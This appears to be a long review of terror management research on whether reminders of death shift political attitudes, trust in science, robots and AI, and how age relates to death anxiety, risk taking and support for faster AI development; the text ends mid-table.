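In *Are Conservatives More Sensitive to Threat Than Liberals?*, Crawford (2017) argues that Jost defines both threat and conservatism too broadly. He thinks Americans who supported Bush after the September 11 attacks were rallying round their leader. Landau and colleagues' own data fit this, since students who became much keener on Bush did not describe themselves as more conservative. Crawford also cites research by Alan Lambert and colleagues, in which reminders of the attacks increased support for Bush, the flag and the Iraq war but did not move liberals to the right on abortion or gay rights. Approval of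 Democratic presidents has risen after crises too. Franklin Roosevelt's rose by 12 points after Pearl Harbor, and John F. Kennedy's by 13 after the Cuban missile crisis.

Landau and colleagues had considered and rejected a similar explanation, that a common enemy unites people. Two raters found no mention of terrorism or war in what participants wrote about death, which is reasonable evidence that the students were not consciously thinking about an enemy. But this evidence doesn't support Jost's argument, because thoughts of death can increase support for a leader without making anyone more right-wing.

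Crawford also distinguishes between threats to physical safety and threats to meaning, such as uncertainty or evidence against one's beliefs. He argues that liberals and conservatives react in the same way to threats to meaning, but that social conservatives, who favour traditional morality, react more strongly to physical danger. Economic views follow a different pattern, since people who crave security may want a larger welfare state. Crawford classes reminders of death as threats to meaning, though they could belong to either category. He acknowledges that no experiment had yet compared both kinds of threat and measured both social and economic conservatism, so his model was largely untested when he proposed it.

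Jost's strongest evidence concerns the wider idea of threat. People who see the world as dangerous tend to be more conservative (r between .12 and .31), a pattern found in 112 of 186 tests. This evidence is also the most open to doubt about cause, because conservative politicians and media may persuade their followers that the world is dangerous. Studies of people exposed to real threats, such as terrorist attacks, avoid some of this problem, and their correlations for individuals are .07 to .14. Jost and colleagues report much higher correlations, .29 to .66, for whole states or countries. These are not comparable with the correlations for individuals, because averaging over thousands of people removes most of the personal differences that make those correlations small.

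A small rightward shift after real attacks therefore seems plausible, although it is unclear how much of it is support for whoever is in charge. Fear of death may not explain either the shift or the support. People may want stronger security after an attack, for example, because they now think another is more likely.

### Elections and attitudes to change

The evidence from 2012 rules out effects as large as those reported in 2004, at least for that election, but not a small effect. An effect of 0.20, at the edge of Sterling and colleagues' interval, would move an evenly divided electorate to about 58 to 42, enough to decide almost any presidential race. But that would require all voters to think about death shortly before voting, and the reminder to push most of them the same way. Where experimenters did find movement, it was towards the Republican in 2004 and the Democrat in 2016, so a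 campaign strategist would not know which candidate reminders of death would help.

Leaders do gain support after wars and terrorist attacks. Bush's approval rating rose from about 50% to nearly 90% within days of September 11. An attack also brings anger, constant news coverage and a temporary truce between the parties, so experiments that use a writing task cannot show how much of the gain came from thoughts of death.

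The best test of attitudes to change in general is Bäck and colleagues' second experiment, because it described one candidate as favouring continuity and the other as favouring reform. People preferred the continuity candidate with or without a reminder of death. Even that preference may have had little to do with change, since the reformer was also a businessman with no record in office, who in 2019 would have reminded many participants of Trump. Democrats, the supposed party of change, preferred the experienced candidate by 13 points, and Republicans had no preference.

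The Swedish link between death anxiety and resistance to change is the main remaining reason to think that fear of death makes people wary of new things. It concerns a lasting trait, comes from one modest sample and could have several causes. Neither this link nor the experiments with reminders of death justify predicting that someone will oppose a particular change because she has been thinking about death.

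## Trust in science and technology

Trust in a tool, views of science as a way of understanding the world, and views on how fast technology should advance are different attitudes. A patient can let a robot operate on her knee, doubt that science explains everything worth knowing, and want companies to develop AI more slowly. Researchers have reminded people of death and then measured attitudes of the first two kinds, but nobody appears to have done this with the third kind, at least for AI.

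### Comfort and threat

Terror management theorists can expect a reminder of death to raise or lower any of these attitudes. Technology can give people a feeling of control, and medicine may give them extra years. Someone who believes that humanity is steadily improving can see herself as part of something that will outlast her, which the theory's founders would call symbolic immortality. If technology supports her worldview in one of these ways, they would expect her to value it more after thinking about death.

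The same machine may threaten someone else's worldview. Many people believe that humans are special, and a robot that looks and talks like a person makes that harder to believe. A religious person may feel that engineers who build thinking machines are playing God. In their review of consumer experiments, Arendsen and colleagues class a preference for old products over new ones as a way of protecting one's culture. By that reasoning, thinking about death should make an unfamiliar gadget less attractive.

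Some robots might themselves remind people of death. *Mortality salience and the uncanny valley* (2005) observes that small flaws in appearance or movement seem eerie only in robots that look very human. It suggests that such robots stir an innate fear of death and the cultural defences against it.

Technology can also threaten people in ways unrelated to death. Dolan (2026), in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, describes research in which highly capable robots made people feel less in control of their lives, which increased their preference for clear social rankings.

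People could react to a reminder of death in so many ways that the theory makes predictions that could easily prove wrong only about particular people. A researcher would have to find out what someone believes about science, God or human uniqueness, and then predict which way the reminder will move them. Non-religious people who trust science are the obvious group to test first, because they can't rely on an afterlife.

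### Science in place of religion

Zarzeczna and Preston describe two experiments from 2013 in which Farias and three colleagues tested this idea. In the first, general stress strengthened belief in science. In the second, among 60 non-religious people, those who had written about death agreed more strongly that science is the best way to understand the world.

The second experiment was small. If the groups were equal, each had 30 people, and only a difference of about 0.52 standard deviations or more would be significant. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to assume a true effect of 0.37, which an experiment of this size would detect less than a third of the time.

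In a 2019 follow-up to the stress finding, two of the original researchers found that affirming a belief in science did not protect scientists from acute stress. Religious belief didn't protect religious people either. This counts against the idea that belief in science is comforting, but the study did not repeat the first experiment, which tested whether stress increases belief in science.

Zarzeczna and Preston then ran a much larger experiment on death and science, the only registered report among the experiments in this section. They recruited 798 non-religious people online, half of them in Britain and half in the United States. Participants spent at least five minutes writing about either their own death or dental pain, then completed a mood checklist as a delay.

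Zarzeczna and Preston used a slightly different outcome from Farias and colleagues. They measured what they call spirituality of science, with statements saying, for example, that science makes a person feel deeply connected to everything. They made the change because other researchers had found that people who see science as the best way of knowing tend to find less meaning in life. That belief might therefore be a poor source of comfort, and awe at the universe seemed a better candidate.

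On a seven-point scale, people who had written about death scored 4.61 and the others 4.52. The difference is 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22. The data were about seven times more probable if the reminder had no effect than if it had one. Starting from even odds, that puts the chance of an effect at about 12%. The interval still includes 0.17, Schimmack's estimate for the older literature, and an experiment of this size would detect an effect that large about three times in five.

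Zarzeczna and Preston also predicted a larger effect among people with a strong belief in science, but the analysis they report adjusts for that belief and does not test whether the effect grows with it. They measured belief in science before the writing task, so they could not see whether thinking about death raised it. Farias and colleagues' finding that it did therefore still seems to lack a direct replication.

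Of the people who wrote about death, 35% described feeling anxious about it and 29% said they were not afraid. Others described sadness at leaving their families, mixed feelings, or no feelings at all. Anxiety was more common among those who wrote about dental pain, at 56%.

The result was still null when Zarzeczna and Preston left out the participants who were not afraid, as some of the theory's defenders might blame it on them. The remaining 251 differed from the dental-pain group by only 0.10 standard deviations (p = .23). The printed test statistic, 4.45, would be significant, but it is probably a misprint for 1.45, which matches the p-value.

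Running the experiment online also does little to explain its result, since preregistered replications by Vail and colleagues in 2019, which Zarzeczna and Preston cite, succeeded both online and in the laboratory. However, Zarzeczna and Preston had to discard 98 people who correctly guessed what the study was about, which shows how familiar the procedure has become to people who take surveys for money.

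### Progress and longer life

Rutjens and colleagues reported in 2010 that people believe more strongly in social progress after losing their sense of control. This finding fits an account based on control better than one based on reminders of death, since people who feel powerless may like to think that the world is improving whether or not they have been thinking about death. Belief in progress is also vaguer than trust in any technology, because someone can expect society to become fairer without wanting faster computers.

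Tracy and colleagues reported in 2011 that, after a reminder of death, people were more likely to accept a theory that offered meaning and purpose. This could work against science, because the best-supported explanation of a disease or an earthquake often contains no purpose, and people looking for purpose may prefer an unscientific alternative.

Technology to postpone death is a special case because it would address the threat itself. In 2018 Lifshin and colleagues reported that reminders of death raised support for indefinite life extension, meaning medicine that would put off death with no fixed limit, among less religious people. This fits the theory, since believers expect to live on in heaven and so have less need of such medicine.

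A simpler explanation than worldview defence is that thinking about death makes people want to avoid it, and that those who expect an afterlife mind it less. The finding also depends on splitting people by religiosity, and an early version of Chen and colleagues' review found that tests of moderators had lower power than other tests. Even a solid result here would be weak evidence about attitudes to technology in general, since someone may want a cure for ageing and still dislike robots. Older and younger people may also value extra years differently.

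### Coffee machines with faces

Marketing researchers have asked whether people thinking about death want products that look human. They reason that thoughts of death make people want company and control, and that a machine with a face provides a little of both.

Sonmez, Nart and Altunışık (2024) ran two experiments with Turkish students in the early months of the pandemic. Some students read about how deadly COVID-19 was and wrote about their thoughts of death, while the others read and wrote about film awards. All the students then judged a tea and coffee machine. One version had two buttons side by side, like eyes, and the other had them one above the other.

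In the first experiment, each of the 219 students saw one version, and neither the reminder nor the face made any difference. In the second, 172 students saw both, and about 83% preferred the coffee machine with the face, whether or not they had written about death. The reminder did bring death to mind. On average, students who had written about death completed 1.02 of four word fragments with death-related words, against 0.67 for the others. That gap of 0.43 standard deviations is more than twice the one Rife and colleagues found.

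The researchers call their experiments highly powered, but this is true only for very large effects. They planned the first to detect a "medium" effect, which in a design with four groups means that the reminder would have to change opinions of one machine by a full standard deviation more than opinions of the other. If the reminder raised liking for the machine with the face by 0.37 standard deviations and did not affect liking for the plain one, the first experiment would detect the difference about 28% of the time. The second would detect it about half the time, because each student rated both machines. The data are public, but the article does not describe any preregistration.

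*Anthropomorphic Design in Mortality Salience Situations* (2024) reports the opposite result for almost the same product. The 160 participants, recruited at Ningbo University in China, imagined either their own death or having a tooth pulled, and each then rated one coffee machine, with or without human features. Those who imagined death rated the human-like machine 5.40 out of 7 on average and the plain one 2.76. Those who imagined having a tooth pulled rated the plain one slightly higher, at 3.88 compared with 3.43.

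The published statistics imply that ratings hardly varied within each group, so the gap between 5.40 and 2.76 is 4.6 standard deviations. If you picked one student at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the human-like machine would give the higher rating about 999 times in 1,000. It is hard to believe that two short answers about dying could have so large an effect. The students also rated the machine straight after the writing task, so the result would not be a distal defence even if it were real. A later experiment added a distraction and still reported a preference for human-like products, which the article attributes to a feeling of closeness.

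Many people buy technology partly to impress others, so research on status products is a useful comparison. Arendsen, van Koningsbruggen and Fransen (2026) found that a reminder of death changed two of 29 beliefs about buying such products, when one or two would be expected to change by chance alone. The reminder did not change participants' intention to buy.

### Robot surgeons and hotel staff

Two pieces of research come closest to testing whether a reminder of death changes trust in AI. Both concern robots, and in both the effect depended on how human the robot looked.

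*Going under Dr. Robot's knife* (2024) describes an experiment that measured 196 people's trust in a surgical robot that works without a human operator, and their willingness to let it operate. Some saw a more human-like robot and others a less human-like one, and half of each group first received a reminder of death. Without the reminder, people trusted the human-like robot more. The reminder raised trust in the less human-like robot to about the same level and left trust in the human-like one unchanged. Women were less positive than men about both.

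There is one published experiment in which thinking about death increased trust in an autonomous machine. It had roughly 49 people in each of the four groups. If the reminder truly raised trust in one robot by 0.37 standard deviations and left trust in the other unchanged, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. The experiment also had no human surgeon for comparison, so it cannot show whether thinking about death increased trust in robots or just made people readier to accept an operation, whoever or whatever performed it.

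*Humanoid versus non-humanoid robots* (2022), by Xing Liu, Lisa Wan and Xiao Yi, reports six studies of service robots like those in hotels. After reminders of death, people were more reluctant to use human-like robots than other robots. Liu and colleagues found that people were reluctant because they felt that robots threaten human identity. The reluctance weakened when the researchers encouraged people to think about the distant future, which they say reduces existential anxiety.

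In both the surgery and the hotel research, thinking about death made people favor the human-like robot less relative to the other one. That may be a real pattern, but the details don't match. If human-like robots threaten human identity, trust in the human-like surgeon should have fallen, and it did not. The coffee-machine experiments suggest a different conclusion.

| Research | Participants | Product | Effect of a death reminder on preference for the human-like version |
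|---|---|---|---|
| *Going under Dr. Robot's knife* | 196 people | Surgical robot | Fell, because trust in the other robot rose |
| Liu and colleagues | Six studies | Service robots | Fell, because people felt that human identity was under threat |
| Sonmez and colleagues | 219 and 172 Turkish students | Coffee machine | No significant effect |
| *Anthropomorphic Design in Mortality Salience Situations* | 160 people at a Chinese university | Coffee machine | Rose by an implausible amount |

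A defender of the theory could find a reason for each result, since a surgeon, a hotel porter and a coffee machine are very different. The disagreement between the two coffee-machine articles is harder to explain, because they used nearly the same product and disagree completely. Neither robot finding seems to have been independently replicated.

*Preference for robot service or human service in hotels?* reports four experiments in which people preferred hotels with robot staff when COVID-19 was on their minds. This preference can be explained without any effect of death reminders. Robots don't breathe on guests, so anyone trying to avoid infection has a practical reason to prefer them.

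No one appears to have published an experiment in which people are reminded of death and then asked whether companies should develop AI faster or governments should slow them down. Such an experiment would be cheap. The theory suggests that the reminder might make non-religious admirers of science keener on fast AI development and religious people warier of it, so a researcher could recruit equal numbers of each. If the reminder moved the two groups by 0.17 standard deviations in opposite directions, the overall average would not change, but about 1,100 people in total would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups' responses.

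### Existential worry and attitudes to AI

Because there are no experiments on AI itself, the remaining evidence comes from surveys that compare people's worries with their opinions. These surveys measure lasting traits, so they cannot show what a reminder of death would do.

For the master's thesis *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety*, Ermut (2024) surveyed 323 Turkish adults recruited through social media, about 70% of them women. Questionnaires measured their attitudes to AI, anxiety about AI, and existential concerns about death, meaninglessness and loneliness. Existential concern had almost no association with attitudes to AI (r = .02). The thesis reports this correlation as highly significant, which must be a mistake, since chance would produce one at least as large about seven times in ten in a sample this size. The data rule out a correlation much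 above .13.

Existential concern was weakly correlated with anxiety about AI (r = .23), accounting for about 5% of the variation. People who worry a lot may score high on any questionnaire about worry, so this need not mean that AI causes fears about existence. Attitudes to AI and anxiety about it were strongly correlated (r = −.68), which makes it odder that existential concern was related only to anxiety. The four groups that Ermut compared, from AI developers to people who never use it, did not differ significantly on any of the questionnaires.

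Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 American adults about the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. People who feared it more had less favourable attitudes to AI (a rank correlation of −.30). This is unsurprising, because the questions were about fear of AI, covering matters such as AI becoming uncontrollable and the fate of future generations. Someone could fear the singularity without being much afraid of their own death, or the reverse.

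The fuller analysis by Coelho and colleagues is hard to interpret. When they put fear and general feelings about the singularity into the same model, fear had a positive total effect on attitudes, although the simple correlation was negative. Fearful people also tended to have negative feelings, and the two measures probably overlap too much for the model to separate them.

Religion has a clearer link with attitudes to AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that, in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, those who were more religious were more anxious about AI. A second survey, of 411 religious Americans, also linked stronger religiosity to negative views of AI, and suggested that reluctance to interfere with nature was part of the reason. Among Coelho and colleagues' participants, those who were more religious expected worse consequences from the singularity, but their general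 attitudes to AI were no different. These results fit the idea that AI threatens some religious worldviews. Terror management theorists would add that the threat matters because those worldviews protect people from the fear of death. The surveys don't test that explanation, and a believer may object to machines in God's role on moral grounds, without thinking about her own death.

Five of Ermut's 22 questions on existential concern measured fear of death. The four groups had similar average scores on those five, between 10.9 and 11.6. The thesis gives correlations with attitudes to AI only for the total score, but anyone with the data could quickly calculate them for the five questions on fear of death.

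## Age, fear of death and years left to live

Old age could act as a constant reminder of death, since a 75-year-old has usually been to more funerals than a 25-year-old and has fewer years left. If it did, experiments on students who have just written about dying would also show how older people think. Older people would think about death more than younger people do, and probably fear it more. They would also judge other people much as those students do, and a further reminder would have little effect.

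### Fear of death falls with age

Older people seem to be less afraid of death. In one of the two studies in *Death across the lifespan* (2017), a survey of 2,363 adults, older people reported fewer thoughts about death. In the other, which followed 9,815 adults for four years, death anxiety also declined with age, and people with more social support were less anxious later on. However, Kalish and Reynolds reported in 1977 that older people think about their own death more often than younger people do.

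How fear of death changes within old age is less clear. *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* describes an earlier meta-analysis, which concluded that fear of death falls between middle age and old age and that age then stops predicting it. But Chen and Cong (2024), in *Age Differences in Death Attitudes in the Context of Multidimensional Tornado Impacts*, found that people over 75 were less likely to fear death intensely than those aged 65 to 74, while those aged 18 to 34 were more likely to. All 1,067 participants had been exposed to tornadoes, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The effect of age may also depend on what people fear about death. In another study, people aged 75 to 84 were more worried than those aged 60 to 74 about what would happen to their bodies, but no more worried about the unknown.

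Terror management theorists can reply that questionnaires measure only the fear that people notice and admit. In-Mind's *Dealing with Death in Later Life*, a summary by researchers in the field, reports that younger people who said they had little fear of death have sometimes reacted more defensively to reminders of it. An 80-year-old who says she is at peace with dying might still react to such a reminder, and finding out would require giving her one.

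### Reminding older people of death

Major (2013), in *Older Adults and Generativity*, found that of more than 400 terror management studies, only a handful were experiments that focused on older adults. Most of the research took place at universities, with participants aged 18 to 24.

Maxfield, Pyszczynski and colleagues (2007), in *Age-Related Differences in Responses to Thoughts of One's Own Death*, asked younger and older adults to judge people who had broken moral rules. In their first experiment, younger adults judged more harshly after a reminder of death, but older adults did not. Their second experiment added a subtler reminder, a word-search puzzle in which some of the words to find were related to death. Younger adults became harsher after either reminder, while older adults became more lenient after the puzzle.

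Some of these results fit the idea that old age is a constant reminder of death. According to In-Mind, older adults in the control group were harsher than younger ones, as they should be if death is always on their minds, though they may simply have grown up with stricter rules. The lack of any change in the first experiment also fits, since a reminder should have little effect on someone who is always thinking about death. The leniency does not fit, because if thoughts of death had made older people harsh, more such thoughts should not have made them more lenient.

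Bashir's doctoral thesis, *An examination of Terror Management Theory with older adults*, reports individual interviews with 150 people aged 65 to 96, who judged moral offences and rated essays for and against the United States. Writing about death made no significant difference, whatever the person's age or sex. With about 75 people in each group, the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the 2010 average of 0.75, and had about a 60% chance of detecting Chen and colleagues' 0.37.

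Other experiments have also found that older people react differently, though not always in the same way:

- In *The moderating role of executive functioning in older adults* (2012), by some of the same researchers as the 2007 study, reminders made older people with strong planning and reasoning skills more tolerant of wrongdoers, and those with weaker skills more punitive.
- *Age Differences in the Effects of Mortality Salience on the Correspondence Bias* looked at the tendency to blame someone's behaviour on their character and overlook their circumstances. Reminders of death strengthened it in younger adults only.
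- Ma-Kellams, Harrison and Nguyen (2021), in *Mortality Salience and Uncertainty Threat among Younger vs. Older Adults*, found that older adults became less defensive after thinking about death or uncertainty. Younger adults did not.

The last study did not find the usual increase in defensiveness among younger adults either. The large replications described earlier cast doubt on that increase in the whole group of studies. If a reminder of death barely affects students, some of the apparent age differences may come from chance results among the young.

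Reminders of death do seem to make older people more concerned for future generations, a concern psychologists call generativity. Major recruited 179 people aged 60 to 89 at senior centres in Edmonton, Canada. Those who did the puzzle with hidden death words rated themselves as more generative than those who wrote about death or dental pain. The puzzle did not make them rate their children or grandchildren as more successful, apart from one question about grandchildren's common sense. In two further studies described in In-Mind, reminders increased concern for future generations among older adults but not younger ones. Older people in those studies also preferred a legacy that would help others to one that would make them famous. This is the most consistent result for older adults, but it comes from a few small studies by researchers who work on the theory.

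Familiarity with death might explain why older people react less to reminders of it. Major describes a study in which older adults and students training to be morticians felt similar disgust at death, and both groups felt less than other university students. The trainee morticians were young, so exposure to death may matter more than age. But people who are easily disgusted probably don't choose that career.

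It is also unclear whether older people respond to reminders of death in particular. Johnson's (2011) thesis, *The Unconscious Influence of Mortality Salience on Younger and Older Adults*, gave 59 younger and 52 older adults word searches containing either death-related or other negative words, then timed their reactions to captions on pictures. Younger adults reacted faster to emotional captions after the death words, while older adults reacted faster after the other negative words. The study had no neutral word search, so it can't show how either group would have reacted without unpleasant words.

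### The Chinese study that splits people at 35

*Coping with mortality salience* (2023) tested whether thinking about death makes Chinese people believe more strongly in reincarnation, in one experiment with 140 people under 35 and another with 172 people aged 35 or over. The reminder of death significantly strengthened belief in the younger group (d = 0.36) but not in the older group (d = 0.22, p = .15). With samples this small, the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that the effect depends on age.

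As the researchers had predicted, the reminder of death increased death anxiety in the younger group only among people low in connection thinking, a tendency to see things as related to one another. In the older group, it did so only among people high in connection thinking.

Age is only one possible reason for the reversal. The younger participants were recruited at Peking University and read about cancer patients, while the older ones took part online and unscrambled sentences about death. Answers to the questions about connection thinking were also not very consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.56 in the younger group and 0.49 in the older one. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The older group's average age was 45, so the study provides little evidence about old age. The older group was, if anything, more afraid of death than the younger group, scoring about 3.9 out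 of 7 against 3.2. Many people in their forties have children and ageing parents to look after, which may make them more afraid of dying.

The experiments don't support treating older people as if they were students constantly reminded of death. The large replications suggest that reminders do almost nothing, and if so, constant reminders are a poor explanation for older people's attitudes. Even if reminders do have an effect, older people seem to respond to them differently from students.

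### How long people expect to live

Older people have fewer years left, but their choices depend on how many years they think they have. The economists Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle reported in 2019 that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate them. In China, *The effect of subjective life expectancy* found from surveys between 2011 and 2018 that people under 60 generally underestimated their chances. The paper suggests that people judge their chances by how long their parents and grandparents lived, which is misleading when life expectancy is rising.

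If the young underestimate how long they will live and the old overestimate it, their time horizons are closer together than life tables imply, which can change decisions. In the earlier example, learning to use a device took 120 hours, and the time saved was worth only about 100 hours to someone with twelve years left. If that person expects to live sixteen more years, the savings seem worth about 126 hours, and learning to use the device makes sense.

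A reminder of death could also change how long people expect to live. *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* tested this with 134 people aged 57 to 87 attending a lecture series. They wrote about either death or intense pain, answered 80 questions about their mood and self-esteem, and then said what age they expected to reach. Those who wrote about death expected to die slightly sooner than those who wrote about pain, but the difference was not significant (p = .11).

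The reminder had no effect on people aged 73 or over. Among the younger participants, it lengthened the estimates of people high in neuroticism, a tendency to be anxious, by 7.9 years and shortened the estimates of those low in neuroticism by 5.8 years. The researchers had predicted the longer estimates among anxious people. But the younger group had only about 74 people, and a difference of nearly 14 years is a lot to attribute to two short answers. Also, according to the theory, people deny that death is near while they are still thinking about it, and 80 questions had probably taken their minds off it. The result is a reason to measure time horizons in future experiments, but it is too fragile to show that reminders reliably change them.

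### Who wants a longer life

Surveys suggest that older people are no keener than younger people on medicine that postpones death. If old age worked like a reminder of death, they might be especially keen, because Lifshin and colleagues' less religious participants were keener on such medicine after a reminder.

In its 2013 survey *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Overall, 38% said yes and 56% said no. Among adults under 50, 42% said yes, compared with 34% of those aged 50 or over. Sex made about as much difference as age, with 43% of men and 34% of women saying yes. Respondents thought others were keener than they were, with 68% saying that most people would want the treatments. More than half had never heard of the idea, so many of the answers were first impressions.

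Barnett and Helphrey (2021), in *Who wants to live forever?*, found no significant age difference in willingness to take a life-extending treatment among 593 young adults, 272 younger-old adults and 46 older-old adults. In each group, the most common answer was that they would not take it. This does not contradict Pew's result, because a sample of this size would miss a true gap of eight percentage points about one time in three. The oldest group, with only 46 people, is too small to tell us much about people of that age. Older people chose a later age at which to stop ageing than younger people did.

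It matters a great deal whether a survey asks people what age they want to reach or how many more years they want. Cicirelli (2011), in *Elders' Attitudes toward Extending the Healthy Life Span*, describes a German survey that asked people aged 20 to 90 how long they wanted to live. They said about 85 on average, with little difference between age groups. At that average, a 25-year-old wants about 60 more years and a 75-year-old wants about ten.

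Cicirelli interviewed 109 healthy, active Americans aged 60 to 99. About a quarter were at least somewhat favourable to living past 120, and about a fifth to living forever. People who accepted death more readily were less interested. Cicirelli also reports that older participants were less favourable, but this is partly a statistical artefact. Age did not significantly predict attitudes until he adjusted for the age people wanted to reach, which he had calculated by adding the extra years they wanted to their current age. Among people who want to live to 95, an 85-year-old wants ten more years and a 65-year-old wants thirty, so the adjusted analysis compares older people with younger people who want more extra years.

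Cicirelli also asked the participants what they would do with different amounts of time left, specifying good health in every case except the last, six months. With endless life, 26% of their answers were about personal achievement and 25% about helping others. Relationships accounted for 20% of answers with ten years left and 29% with six months left. Preparing for death made up 39% of the six-month answers. This fits socioemotional selectivity theory, the idea that people care more about close relationships as their time runs short. Because the same people answered every version, differences between generations can't explain the changes. But imagining having six months to live is also a strong reminder of death, so the comparison between endless life and ten years is better evidence about time horizons.

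### Age and different kinds of risk

Older people generally say they take fewer risks. In a 2023 analysis of surveys that followed the same people over time, Liu and colleagues found that willingness to take risks declined with age, both in general and in areas such as money, driving and health. The pattern is less clear in studies of behaviour. Bagaïni and colleagues pooled behavioural measures in a 2023 review and found no significant relationship between age and risk taking.

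Ordali and Rapallini (2024), in *Aging and Financial Risk-Taking*, help to explain the difference by separating three ways of measuring financial risk. They pooled 95 results from 49 studies:

| Measure | Example | Results | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | Whether you would put 10% of your savings into something that each month either doubles or halves in value | 41 | Older people avoid risk more |
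| Lotteries | Choosing between gambles with stated odds | 26 | Older people avoid risk more |
| Learning tasks | The Iowa gambling task, or pumping up a balloon that may burst | 28 | Depends partly on how people learn the task |

In the balloon task, each pump earns points but raises the chance that the balloon will burst and the points will be lost. Players discover the best strategy only by playing. Someone slow to learn that the balloon can usually take more air will look cautious, while a slow learner in the Iowa task will look reckless. Slower learning can therefore make older people seem more cautious in one task and less cautious in the other, even if their attitude to risk has not changed.

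Ordali and Rapallini found that cognitive ability and health also explained a significant part of the variation between the survey results. An older person may avoid a gamble because working out the odds is tiring or because she might need the money for care, without thinking about death or how long she has left.

The meta-analysis left out studies that measured risk by the share of a person's wealth in risky assets, because financial advisers often influence those choices. It also converted many results into a difference between a typical young adult of about 23 and an older adult of about 69, which assumes that attitudes change at a steady rate. If people become more cautious in their twenties and then change little until 70, the average would not show this pattern.

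The decline in financial risk taking with age fits the economic argument that older people have less time to earn back what they lose. Having fewer years left should also make older people more willing to risk their lives for an immediate benefit, but the financial data don't test this prediction. In the surveys that Liu and colleagues analysed, older people also reported taking fewer risks with driving and health, which seems to go against it. But the surveys are a weak test because they covered risk in general and didn't specify what people stood to gain. A fairer test would offer a specific benefit, such as a treatment that relieves pain but carries a small risk of death, and compare people who expect to live for different lengths of time.

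### Ageing, generations and events

An age gap in a survey can have three causes. People may change as they get older (an age effect). People born at different times may differ throughout their lives (a cohort effect). Or something may change everybody at once (a period effect), which can make a change over time look like ageing.

Suppose researchers ask people in 2000 and again in 2020 to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. These invented scores show why the causes are hard to separate.

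| Year of birth | Score in 2000 | Score in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 4 (aged 70) | 3 (aged 90) |
| 1950 | 5 (aged 50) | 4 (aged 70) |
| 1970 | 6 (aged 30) | 5 (aged 50) |
| 1990 | Not surveyed | 6 (aged 30) |

Two explanations fit the scores equally well. People could lose a point every 20 years as they age. Alternatively, ageing could have no effect, with each generation one point bolder than the generation born 20 years before it and events between 2000 and 2020 making everybody one point more cautious. If these trends continued steadily, more surveys would not show which explanation is right, because a person's age is always the year of the survey minus the year of birth.

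Researchers must therefore either assume, for example, that generations do not differ steadily, or look for changes that are not steady. A financial crisis can make people of every age more cautious within a year or two, which gradual ageing would not do. Ordali and Rapallini describe Italian research that used the 2008 crisis in this way and also examined whether any change came from lost wealth, lower expected income or emotion.

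Most surveys of life extension provide only one column of such a table. Pew's eight-point gap could mean that people lose interest in living to 120 as they age, or that Americans born before about 1963 were never very interested. Someone who was 45 in 2013 is now about 58. If Pew repeated the question and found people in their late fifties as keen as the under-50s were in 2013, a lasting difference between generations would be the more likely explanation, unless the whole country had become keener since.

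## Age and support for faster AI development

Very few Americans of any age want AI developed faster. In 2026 several pollsters asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and only 2% to 8% of adults said "too slowly". Most said "too quickly". The polls differ on whether older or younger people worry more about the pace.

### Opinions on speed and regulation

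The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Asked about the pace of AI's advance, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure" (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In every age group, between 61% and 65% chose "too quickly" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026). About 100 respondents chose "too slowly", too few to compare by age.

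In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*, conducted from 9 to 11 May, 64% of adults under 30 said that AI development was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 or over. Another 33% of the under-30s said that the pace was about right.

The gap may appear because YouGov's published answers don't include "unsure". Pew found that 8% of under-30s and 21% of people aged 65 or over were unsure how AI would affect society. If the same shares were unsure about the speed of AI development, about 68% of younger people with an opinion and 80% of older ones would say "too quickly", which is close to YouGov's figures.

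AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over, the reverse of YouGov's result. The story gives no figures for either group.

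The wording of a survey question affects how many people seem to want faster AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Two in ten chose rapid development, far more than the 2% in Pew's survey, probably because the Fox News question gave a reason for speed and had no middle answer. Most voters in every group still preferred caution.

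Views on regulation differ little by age. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. Both asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI, and whether respondents would support or oppose "the construction of new data centers in your area".

| Survey in 2026 | Opinion | Youngest adults | Oldest adults | All adults |
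|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | AI is advancing too quickly | 61–65% | 61–65% | 63% |
| YouGov, May | AI is moving too fast | 64% | 79% | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Too little regulation | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Too little regulation | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Oppose local data centres | 58% | 41% | 49% |
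| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Oppose local data centres | 70% | 57% | 61% |

In these rows the youngest adults are under 30 and the oldest are 65 or over. Each Annenberg survey had just over 200 people in the youngest group, so that group's figures have a margin of error of about nine points. The differences over regulation are well within that margin. The differences over data centres are larger than chance would usually produce, but people may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no view on how fast AI should advance.

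### Use, trust and optimism

Younger people use AI more than older people, but in most of these surveys they also expect more harm from it.

| Answer | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
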